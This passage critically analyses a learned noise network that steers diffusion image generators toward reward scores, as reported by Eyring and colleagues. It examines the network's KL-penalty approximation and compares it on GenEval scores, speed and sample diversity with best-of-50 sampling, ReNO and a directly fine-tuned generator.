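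$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(z)\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,J - \log\lvert\det(I + J)\rvert\Big]$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. A general result called the data processing inequality says that passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the divergence between them. The images therefore can't have moved further from the generator's distribution than the noise has from a Gaussian.

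This penalty applies to the whole distribution of noise, so it detects consistent shifts that ordinary noise regularisers miss by testing individual arrays. An array with one of its 16,384 noise components raised to 6 still looks typical and passes such a test, but a network that adds 6 to that component every time incurs a penalty of $6^2/2 = 18$.

In the one-dimensional example with $r(x) = x$ and weight $w$, the best network adds $w$. This gives exactly the tilted distribution, so it does the same harm at $w = 6$.

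The approximation is weaker at protecting variety. Suppose the network cancels one noise component, so that it is always zero. The exact divergence is then infinite, because a Gaussian component is never constant, but the training penalty is only half a point on average. Eyring and colleagues prove that the approximation is good if $f(z)$ changes slowly with $z$, but they don't enforce this condition during training.

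The next table gives average GenEval scores. The network recovered about half of ReNO's gain on each generator, while best-of-50 sampling recovered about four fifths of it on the two generators where it was tested.

| | Unmodified | Noise network | Best of 50 | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 | 0.72 | – | 0.76 |

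The network is attractive for its speed, taking 0.3 seconds per image on SANA-Sprint, compared with 15 seconds for best-of-50 sampling and 30 seconds for ReNO. Training it took three days on six H100 processors. If the timings come from similar hardware, the network uses less computation than ReNO, including training, after about 50,000 images.

### Noise network against fine-tuned generator

Eyring and colleagues also fine-tuned SANA-Sprint directly on the same four scorers. This is the closest available comparison between changing the noise and changing the weights. They trained both versions with one-step generation and tested them with more steps.

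| Steps | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | Noise network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning made the generator worse at following prompts and added obvious artifacts to its images. Using fewer LoRA weights didn't help. With the fewest tested, the one-step score fell to 0.59.

Eyring and colleagues credit their principled penalty for the difference. They may be right, but that would be a reason to add a penalty, not to change the noise instead of the weights. They say the equivalent KL penalty is too hard to compute for a fine-tuned one-step generator, so they apparently compared a penalised network with an unpenalised generator. On a many-step generator, Flow-GRPO's KL penalty prevented most of the damage that fine-tuning on GenEval did to image quality.

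The training settings may also have hurt the fine-tuned generator. In a separate experiment that rewarded redness, Eyring and colleagues had to fine-tune the generator at a tenth of the noise network's learning rate to stop it from quickly collapsing to pure red images. Even then, its ImageReward score dropped much more than the noise network's. But for the four preference scorers, they used the higher rate for both the generator and the noise network. They also report GenEval rather than the final target scores, so the fine-tuned generator may have optimised the target scores much further than the noise network did.

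The noise network shares fine-tuning's main drawback, that a learned flaw affects every image, although removing the network restores the original generator. It also made images from different seeds more alike, raising the average DINO similarity from 0.780 to 0.825 over 50 seeds for each of 553 prompts. Eyring and colleagues consider this close to the original and see no collapse. With ReNO, which searches separately for each image, the similarity fell. The generators and prompts were different, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that using one network for every seed reduces variety, even if the generator stays frozen.
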